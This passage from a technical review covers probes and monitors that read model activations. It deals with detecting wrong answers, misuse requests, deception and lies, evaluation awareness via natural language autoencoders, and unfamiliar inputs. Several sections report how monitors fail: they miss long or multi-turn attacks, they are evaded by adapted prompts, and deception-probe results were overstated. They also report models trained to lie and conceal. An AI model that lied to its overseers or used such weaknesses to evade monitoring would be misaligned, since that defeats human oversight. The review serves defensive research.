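Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Before fitting, engineers rescale each number in *h* by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −ln *p* for the true labels.

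Suppose the rescaled hidden state is (1.0, 0.5), the weights are (1.2, −0.8) and the constant is 0.3. The sum is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the probe estimates a 75% chance that the answer is right.

The validation set is needed because a model may have dozens of layers. Even if all of them were equally informative, one would score highest by luck, and its score on the data used to choose it would be too high.

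The labels used to train probes can also be wrong. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with a person's judgement on 100 answers to science questions. Labels from a common measure of word overlap matched the person's judgement 55% of the time, while labels from a language model acting as judge matched it 94% of the time. Probes trained on the language model's labels were also consistently better.

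### Simple probes and small training sets

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain hidden state, often changing the training data and the type of probe at the same time. Srey and colleagues separated these choices. They compared 19 features on seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The features included hidden states, token probabilities, attention patterns and combinations of these.

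On new questions from the dataset used for training, the elaborate features helped little. A linear probe on the hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers, had the highest mean AUROC, 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the last token's final hidden state. Among the output measures, the ten largest token probabilities reached 0.75, while the average of the single largest probability reached only 0.57. The advantage of hidden states over outputs is therefore large or small depending on how much of the output the comparison uses.

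Performance was good with about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels brought modest gains. But the probes' confidence was less reliable than their ranking. The last-token probe had an expected calibration error of 0.22, so a prediction made with 90% confidence can't be assumed to be right 90% of the time.

Larger probes improved results with weak features but did little for hidden states, and they generally did worse on unfamiliar data. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so even a linear probe must learn 4,096 weights from a few hundred labels. It can already fit accidental patterns in the training questions, and a larger probe can fit them more easily, which may explain these results.

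### When the questions change

Each of the seven datasets has short-answer, yes/no or multiple-choice questions, so Srey and colleagues could test probes both on a new dataset of the same kind and on one of a different kind. The first column of AUROCs below shows averages over all five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

| Input to the linear probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same kind | Different kind |
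|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio measures how much attention goes to the question compared with the answer so far. It was excellent on one kind of question but almost useless on others. Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the layers' vectors differ, and the entropy of the token probabilities. It was worse on familiar questions but hardly declined on new ones, probably because three numbers can capture little that is peculiar to one dataset.

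I would not read the table as a recommendation for internal variance, though.

The order of the features changed a lot with another model, Gemma 3 12B. A high value on a single-number measure can also go with right answers in one dataset and wrong answers in another.

In a harder test, the models wrote long texts about 500 people, places, films and other subjects, and language models split the texts into single claims and labelled them. For Qwen3-8B, a last-token probe trained on 256 claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets. The entropy of the token probabilities, which needs no training, averaged 0.68 on those eight sets.

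In the same test, a larger probe generalised less well. With 128 labels, a small neural network scored 0.74 on the original biographies, against 0.72 for the linear probe, but only 0.57 against 0.61 elsewhere. Probes trained on all seven question sets did about as well overall as methods without training, but some scored close to chance on particular subjects. A probe's score on its own benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work in use.

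### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to improve transfer by changing what the probe predicts. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, they trained probes to predict whether a question would produce high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They split the entropies into high and low groups, choosing the threshold that kept the values within each group closest together, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

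Training a probe this way doesn't require correct answers, and once trained, the probe doesn't require repeated sampling. It can even use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95. Some of the highest values came from a set of biomedical questions that included many yes/no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training had included no such passages.

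Semantic entropy probes came within about 0.03 AUROC of correctness probes at detecting wrong answers on familiar tasks, and beat them by 0.02 to 0.11 on new ones. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's own uncertainty is easier to find in its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. But because the probes predict semantic entropy rather than correctness, even a perfect one would rate an error as safe if the model repeated it consistently.

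### Moving a probe to another model

A probe normally works only on the model it was trained on. Another model's hidden states may have a different length, and even when the lengths match, the numbers in them don't have the same meaning. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B have hidden states of the same length, but an ordinary probe trained on one does no better than guessing on the other.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each hidden state through its angles to those of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For an input *x* and anchor *a*ᵢ, the angle is

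*r*ᵢ(*x*) = arccos( *g*(*x*) · *g*(*a*ᵢ) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*ᵢ)‖) )

where *g* joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, so nobody has to match layers between models. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 angles.

Angles help because they stay the same when a model's representations are rotated. If one model represents an input as (1, 0) and an anchor as (1, 1), the angle between them is 45°. A second model might store the same arrangement rotated by 90°, as (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the angle would still be 45°. Real models' representations are not exact rotations of each other, so the method relies on the models arranging examples in similar ways.

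To move a probe, engineers run the anchors through the new model and apply the old weights to the new angles, without any labels from the new model. In one test, probes used the first 128 tokens of a maths solution to predict whether it would be correct. Probes trained on angles from the same model had an average AUROC of 0.818, and transferred probes averaged 0.780. Guessing scores 0.5, so the transferred probes kept 88% (0.280 / 0.318) of the improvement over guessing. Across the other groups of tasks, the share ranged from 85% to 99%.

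Some transfers failed completely, which these averages don't show. On two-choice questions about common misconceptions, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The maths probes scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. The hidden states contained the information, but the transferred weights did not fit it. Transferring a probe avoids the need for new training data, but engineers still need labelled answers from the new model to detect such failures.

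### Recall or truth

Even a probe that transfers well may be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about a subject. Asked where an obscure person was born, a model may give a city with no connection to the name. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Chicago, because the name and the city often appear together in its training data. The second error comes from much the same process as a correct answer.

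The researchers tested this on 12,293 short factual prompts. They blocked the attention step from using the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. On Llama 3 8B, probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69, even with probes trained specifically on such errors.

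The sorting accounts for some of this overlap, because it picks out errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also found the resemblance in measurements the sorting did not use, such as the effect of disturbing the hidden state at the last token. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which users are likely to ask about.

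Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, report somewhat more favourable results. They studied errors that a model repeated in its main answer and in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy was useless for detecting these errors, with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two question sets. Probes trained and tested on the same question set reached 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for errors that varied between samples. Some consistent errors therefore leave a trace in the hidden states, as in the maths example from Liang and colleagues.

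Both sets of results make sense if probes mostly measure how firmly a model recalls something. A low score is then a good reason to suspect a guess, but a high score doesn't rule out a well-learned falsehood. Larger models may not solve this, since Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

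A second model can supply some of the missing knowledge, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same one consistently. The researchers therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

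For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Qwen2.5-72B raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87. The best λ, chosen on validation data, was 1, so the combined score ignored the hidden states of the model that had made the error. The second probe was in effect a fact-check by a better-informed model, and it required running 72 billion parameters on every answer.

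## Probes that detect misuse, deception and other unwanted behaviour

The kind of classifier that predicts whether an answer is right can also learn to recognise a request for help with a cyberattack or a reply meant to deceive. Training data for these tasks is harder to get, because question sets come with thousands of correctness labels, while someone has to write or collect examples of misuse, and researchers disagree about which examples count as deception.

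The evidence may also be in only a few tokens of a very long text, such as one request in the middle of a large program. Since nearly all users are harmless, a false positive rate that would be acceptable for a correctness probe could produce so many false alarms that the real cases are hard to find.

### Pooling the scores of many tokens

A correctness probe can use a single hidden state, such as that of the answer's last token, but a misuse monitor has to combine the hidden states of all the tokens into one score, a step called pooling. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling methods on prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes had to separate requests for help with cyberattacks from all other prompts, including those about legitimate security work.

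Mean pooling gives every token the same weight. For a prompt of *n* tokens with hidden states *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the score is

mean = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Attention pooling gives some tokens more weight than others. A small network first turns each hidden state *x*ⱼ into a shorter vector *y*ⱼ. One learned vector, *q*, then determines the token's weight, and another, *v*, determines its score:

attention = Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ) (*v* · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ)

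The sums above and below the line are running totals, so a system can update the score cheaply as each token arrives. The third option keeps only the highest-scoring token:

maximum = maxⱼ (*v* · *y*ⱼ)

Attention and maximum probes usually have several heads, each with its own learned vectors, and add up the results.

Suppose harmful tokens score 4, all others score −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. Attention pooling gives each harmful token about 20 times the weight of a harmless one, because *q* · *y* is 3 for harmful tokens and 0 for harmless ones. In the last row, one harmless token scores 4 by accident but gets the ordinary weight of a harmless token.

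| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, ten of them harmful | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 tokens, ten of them harmful | −0.95 | −0.16 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray high score | −1.0 | −1.0 | 4 | −0.5 |

Averaging dilutes the signal from harmful tokens. Attention delays this, but in the second row the 990 harmless tokens still outweigh the ten harmful ones. With the maximum, a single stray token is enough to raise an alarm, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would raise a false alarm about 59% of the time.

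The last column shows a compromise design, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. Their probe computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

### The failure on long prompts

The researchers trained their probes on 3,175 examples, all short prompts or multi-turn conversations. They set the alarm thresholds on separate short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The test set added kinds of input absent from both, including very long prompts. The harmless long prompts, mostly code, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

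| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, maximum used after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
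| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The attention probe and the ten-token design perform about equally well on short prompts, so testing only on those would not have shown that the attention probe misses almost nine in ten of the long attacks.

Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but made training 22 times as expensive because the hidden states of such long texts don't fit in the chips' memory. Changing the pooling worked nearly as well with short training examples. An automated search of about 2,500 probe designs with Google's AlphaEvolve system also arrived at designs built around the maximum, the best of which had a test error of 2.5%. The differences between the leading designs were not statistically significant.

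The ten-token probe still missed 26% of the conversations in which a harmful purpose emerged over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. People who adapt their prompts to evade detection can also still get past every kind of monitor tested.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to classify the same prompt with a language model. A cascade uses the probe for the easy cases and the language model for the rest. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between.

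Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using a probe and passing the cases it was unsure about, around 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade did better than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. The two make different mistakes, so Flash can correct some of the probe's doubtful cases, while the probe's confident decisions avoid some of Flash's errors. Another setting had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since used these findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

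Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a similar design after starting with separate language models. These first Constitutional Classifiers screened prompts and replies for help with weapons of mass destruction. They increased computation by 23.7%, according to *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested whether activations that the main model computes anyway could do the same job. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their best cheap probe kept a moving average of the token scores *s*ₜ,

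*m*ₜ = 0.5 *s*ₜ + 0.5 *m*ₜ₋₁

and used its highest value. It performed better than a separate classifier that needs 2% of the main model's computation, and worse than one that needs 9%. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25%. A probe on the mean did worse than the smallest classifier they tested.

The moving average did worse in the Gemini experiments. It missed few long attacks, but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

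The next version also monitors replies while the model writes them, which creates a problem with labels. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% warning on the shared paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by giving each token's error a weight of

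exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

where *z*ₜ is the probe's logit averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If the average is −3 in the opening paragraph and 3 in the instructions, a token in the instructions counts about 400 times as much, so the probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, the most confident false alarm gets the most weight, and training pushes it down.

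The finished system runs a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The system then combines the logits from the probe and the classifier with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination performs better than either alone because the probe and the language model make less similar errors than two language models do.

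The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it act. The probe flagged 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%, so about 99 in 100 of the probe's warnings would not have led to a refusal. Each warning only triggered the second check; this rate would be intolerable if each one blocked a user. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one language-model classifier on everything, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

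The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper compares the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% originally reported for the first generation, but in the paper's own side-by-side comparison, the first generation's rate was 0.073%.

Each of these probes needs a training set for one broad kind of misuse. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that detects smaller elements such as "create content" and "personal information" and combines them with logical rules. An engineer could then write a rule to describe a threat such as phishing.

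### Deception probes

Deception probes address a different risk: that the model itself misleads its users or developers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the best-known one in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They prompted a model to be honest in some examples and dishonest in matching ones, then trained a linear probe to tell the hidden states apart. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

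Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the same probe detected 73.2% of deceptive replies and missed about 27%, up from at most 4%.

The training examples for such probes are very simple. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, with an instruction to pretend to be an honest or dishonest person. The paper tests the resulting probes on ten richer datasets and recommends choosing a probe for a particular kind of deception instead of relying on one probe for every kind.

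### Finding examples that are known to be deceptive

Testing any of these probes requires replies known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have such replies. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

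Misleading behaviour can be much simpler than that. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and so mislead its owner about needing the toilet without any notion of what the owner believes. One way to test whether the dog has such a notion is to see if it changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may also have no notion of what those users believe, and a probe that detects this reflex might not detect planned deception.

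Role-play causes a second difficulty. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but wrote the denial as a scene in a story, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who lies on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience, so a probe trained on replies like this may learn to recognise acting rather than deception.

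A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen through ordinary follow-up questions. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed, this claim was false but not a lie.

Many researchers try to avoid questions about intention by studying lies, defined as statements that the model believes to be false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labels from the Liars' Bench dataset. In its simplest setting, a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got wrong something it otherwise gets right. This rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. It also covers only lies that the model was told to tell.

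Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show that probes do pick up such side effects. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted the normal assistant's answer. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so the probes could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

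In one of their follow-up tests, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that detects truth should score "(13)" higher, but one that has learned to detect obedience will score "[11]" higher. Two similar tests checked whether probes were detecting likely wording or a character's private beliefs instead of truth.

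Each of the eight older probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions. Since the older probes were also linear, their failures are more likely due to their training data than to their linear form.

Cooney and colleagues instead trained 13 models to lie, each to conceal something. One had learned that its user was female and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The model stated both the belief and its plan to deny it in its written reasoning, which is much better evidence that it was lying than an instruction to deceive would be.

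The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Random guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. These scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The best of these detectors applied a probe to the model's hidden states when it was asked afterwards whether it had lied.

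A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. For the same reason, the results don't show how any detector would perform on a model that doesn't write down its intentions. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors may still help alongside other tools in an audit, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

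### Turning activations into text

A probe can only detect what its training labels describe, which is little help to an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic published a more open-ended method, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training has four steps:

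1. Another model writes summaries of many text passages. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the hidden state at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each new hidden state *h*.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector *ĥ* and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².
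4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 and measure progress by the fraction of variance explained. This fraction is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and 1 if they are perfect. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

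Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The team therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

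The auditors also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so in writing. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and counted the reply if any description indicated this suspicion. By this measure, suspicion appeared in more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about it. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

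The measure generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks suspicion. But on one test it showed less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, because 50 tokens were too few to cover a long reply. Reading every token is seldom practical, since each description takes about 500 tokens to write. The measure is therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested.

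Some outside work supports the method. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied it to models trained to conceal a secret word. They used it to describe how each altered model's activations differed from the original's, and the descriptions revealed the word in most cases.

### Why a readable description may be false

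The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked that way, so they treated the descriptions as hypotheses and tested them by other means.

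In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) trace the problem to the training goal, which rewards a description for identifying the hidden state and not for being true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the user is angry" exactly when the user was in a hurry. The reconstructor could learn to turn those words into the right vector, and the pair would get a perfect score even though the description would mislead human readers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

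A different training signal may help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the original reward depends only on the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose one description fits only activations of −1 or 1, and another fits any activation between −1.73 and 1.73. The best guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so both get the same reward even though the first narrows the possibilities to two.

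Lek and colleagues instead reward a description according to the whole range of activations it allows. In three families of open models, this method kept the benefits of the original training while slowing the growth of invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no such growth in Claude, where the rate of false claims was substantial but roughly constant throughout training.

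## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abnormal activations

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the training data and raises an alarm when it is too different. Engineers build the monitor from the training data alone, whereas a probe for misuse or deception also needs examples of what it should detect. Nobody can collect examples of everything a pedestrian detector might meet on the road. SMIRK checks inputs with a second network, an autoencoder, but most of the methods below use numbers that the detector already computes.

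*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways for an input to be out of distribution. A novelty belongs to none of the classes the network was trained to recognise, like a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the input still belongs to one of those classes but the conditions have changed, for example because of rain or a failing sensor. An adversarial attack is a tiny change made deliberately to cause an error.

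### Distance from the training data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's hidden state lies from those of the training images. For each class *k*, they compute the average hidden state *μ*ₖ. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much each activation varies around its class average and which activations rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance between a hidden state *h* and class *k* is

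*d*ₖ² = (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)

and the warning score is the smallest of these distances.

The toy pedestrian detector gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.88 for two different hidden states, (1.5, 0) and (2.5, 1.5). Suppose that on training images of pedestrians the first activation averaged 2.75 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose also that the two varied independently and that the other class is further away. Both hidden states are then 1.27 from the average in ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by its standard deviation first:

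- (1.5, 0): √((1.25 / 1)² + (0.25 / 0.25)²) = 1.6
- (2.5, 1.5): √((0.25 / 1)² + (1.25 / 0.25)²) = 5.0

The second hidden state is very unusual, because its second activation is five standard deviations above average.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, the largest softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. They raised this to 96% by combining the distances from several layers and changing each image very slightly to reduce its distance. Changing the images this way separated the unfamiliar ones from the ordinary ones better.

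*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the same distance to language models' activations and finds that it works well for detecting several types of jailbreak, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep this information by computing the energy

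*E* = −*T* ln Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*)

where *T* is a temperature, normally 1. Large logits give a low energy, which counts as familiar. In one of their examples, an ordinary photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of the training data. But training does not control the energy directly, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities or the training loss.

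In the toy detector, energy and Mahalanobis distance can rank the same hidden states differently. The hidden state (1.5, 0) gives logits of 2 and 0 and an energy of −2.13, while (2.5, 1.5) gives logits of 2.5 and 0.5 and an energy of −2.63. The second state's lower energy marks it as more familiar, although its Mahalanobis distance is three times as large.

In tests with CIFAR-10 and six sets of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence missed 51% of the unfamiliar images on average and energy missed 33%, again with 5% of ordinary images wrongly flagged. Energy raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered AUROC on two of the six sets. Retraining the network to give high energy to a large extra collection of unfamiliar images cut the misses to 3%. Such training helps most if later inputs resemble that collection.

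These figures date from 2018 and 2020 and come from tests on small images that mostly look nothing like the training data, so they are a poor guide to performance on a current system.

### Recording which units were active

A monitor can also store what the network did in training and compare new inputs with the record. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, do this in four steps:

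1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. At a layer near the output, write 1 for each unit whose activation is above zero and 0 for each of the others.
3. Store the resulting patterns separately for each class.
4. In use, raise an alarm if the new pattern differs from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than γ places.

If the only stored pattern is 001, the monitor accepts just 001 when γ is 0. When γ is 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

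The researchers tested different values of γ on images of handwritten digits, 1.19% of which the network misclassified. The last two columns are calculated from that error rate and the other published figures.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
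| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

Loosening the monitor made each alarm more likely to indicate an error, but at the loosest setting about five in six errors raised no alarm. On traffic signs, with a monitor for the stop sign only, raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of flagged images from 33% to 4.6%, and just over half of the remaining alarms were for errors.

Cheng and colleagues point out that an alarm always means the pattern is absent from the stored set, whatever the distribution of inputs. They expect this certainty to make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. But an alarm doesn't show that the answer is wrong, and most of the flagged digits were classified correctly.

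An on-off pattern also loses the size of each activation. For example, the hidden state (2.5, 1.5) becomes 11. The second activation averaged 0.25 in training, so it was sometimes on, and the monitor has probably stored 11. If so, it would accept this very unusual state.

### Boxes around each class

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) store the range of each activation instead. For each class, they draw the smallest box that contains the hidden states of the correctly classified training images, which requires only a minimum and a maximum per unit. When the network predicts a class, the monitor rejects the input if its hidden state is outside the box for that class, so it never rejects an image used to build the boxes.

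Suppose the box for "pedestrian" runs from 0.5 to 5 for the first activation and from 0 to 0.8 for the second. The hidden state (1.5, 0) is inside, and (2.5, 1.5) is outside.

Suppose a real pedestrian in an unusual coat produces a second activation of 0.84, and the monitor raises a false alarm. Making the box 10% larger around its centre extends the upper limit to 0.84 and removes the alarm. But if the network mistakes a traffic cone for a pedestrian and the second activation is 0.82, the larger box also accepts the cone. To accept (2.5, 1.5), the box would have to be 2.75 times as large, so a moderate increase still excludes the most abnormal states.

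Henzinger and colleagues measured this on a network trained on five of the ten digits, with the other five as novelties. Enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms in that test. The right enlargement depends on the data, and engineers can choose it to get a particular false positive rate.

A single box around a class's hidden states can contain a lot of empty space, so the researchers first group the states into clusters and draw a box around each. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures how much space this removes by dividing the large box into equal cells and counting those that the smaller boxes touch. In their example, the large box around five points has 25 cells, and two smaller boxes around the same points touch seven of them, or 28%. With the single box, the monitor would also have accepted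 any hidden state in the other 18 cells.

Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the hidden states of wrong answers. Their monitor accepts a state found only in a box of right answers, reports "uncertainty" if the state is in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. Many "uncertainty" results mean that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate right and wrong answers well. In tests with digits as familiar images and clothing as unfamiliar ones, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many unfamiliar images until the researchers used smaller clusters. The best layer to monitor was the last one for digits and usually the fourth from last for a network trained on clothing, and the researchers found no rule for predicting which layer would be best.

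Boxes also need little computing time and memory. Checking several layers took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. By contrast, storing on-off patterns for a layer of 84 units exhausted the same laptop's 8 gigabytes of memory, and Cheng and colleagues had monitored only a quarter of the units in a layer of that size.

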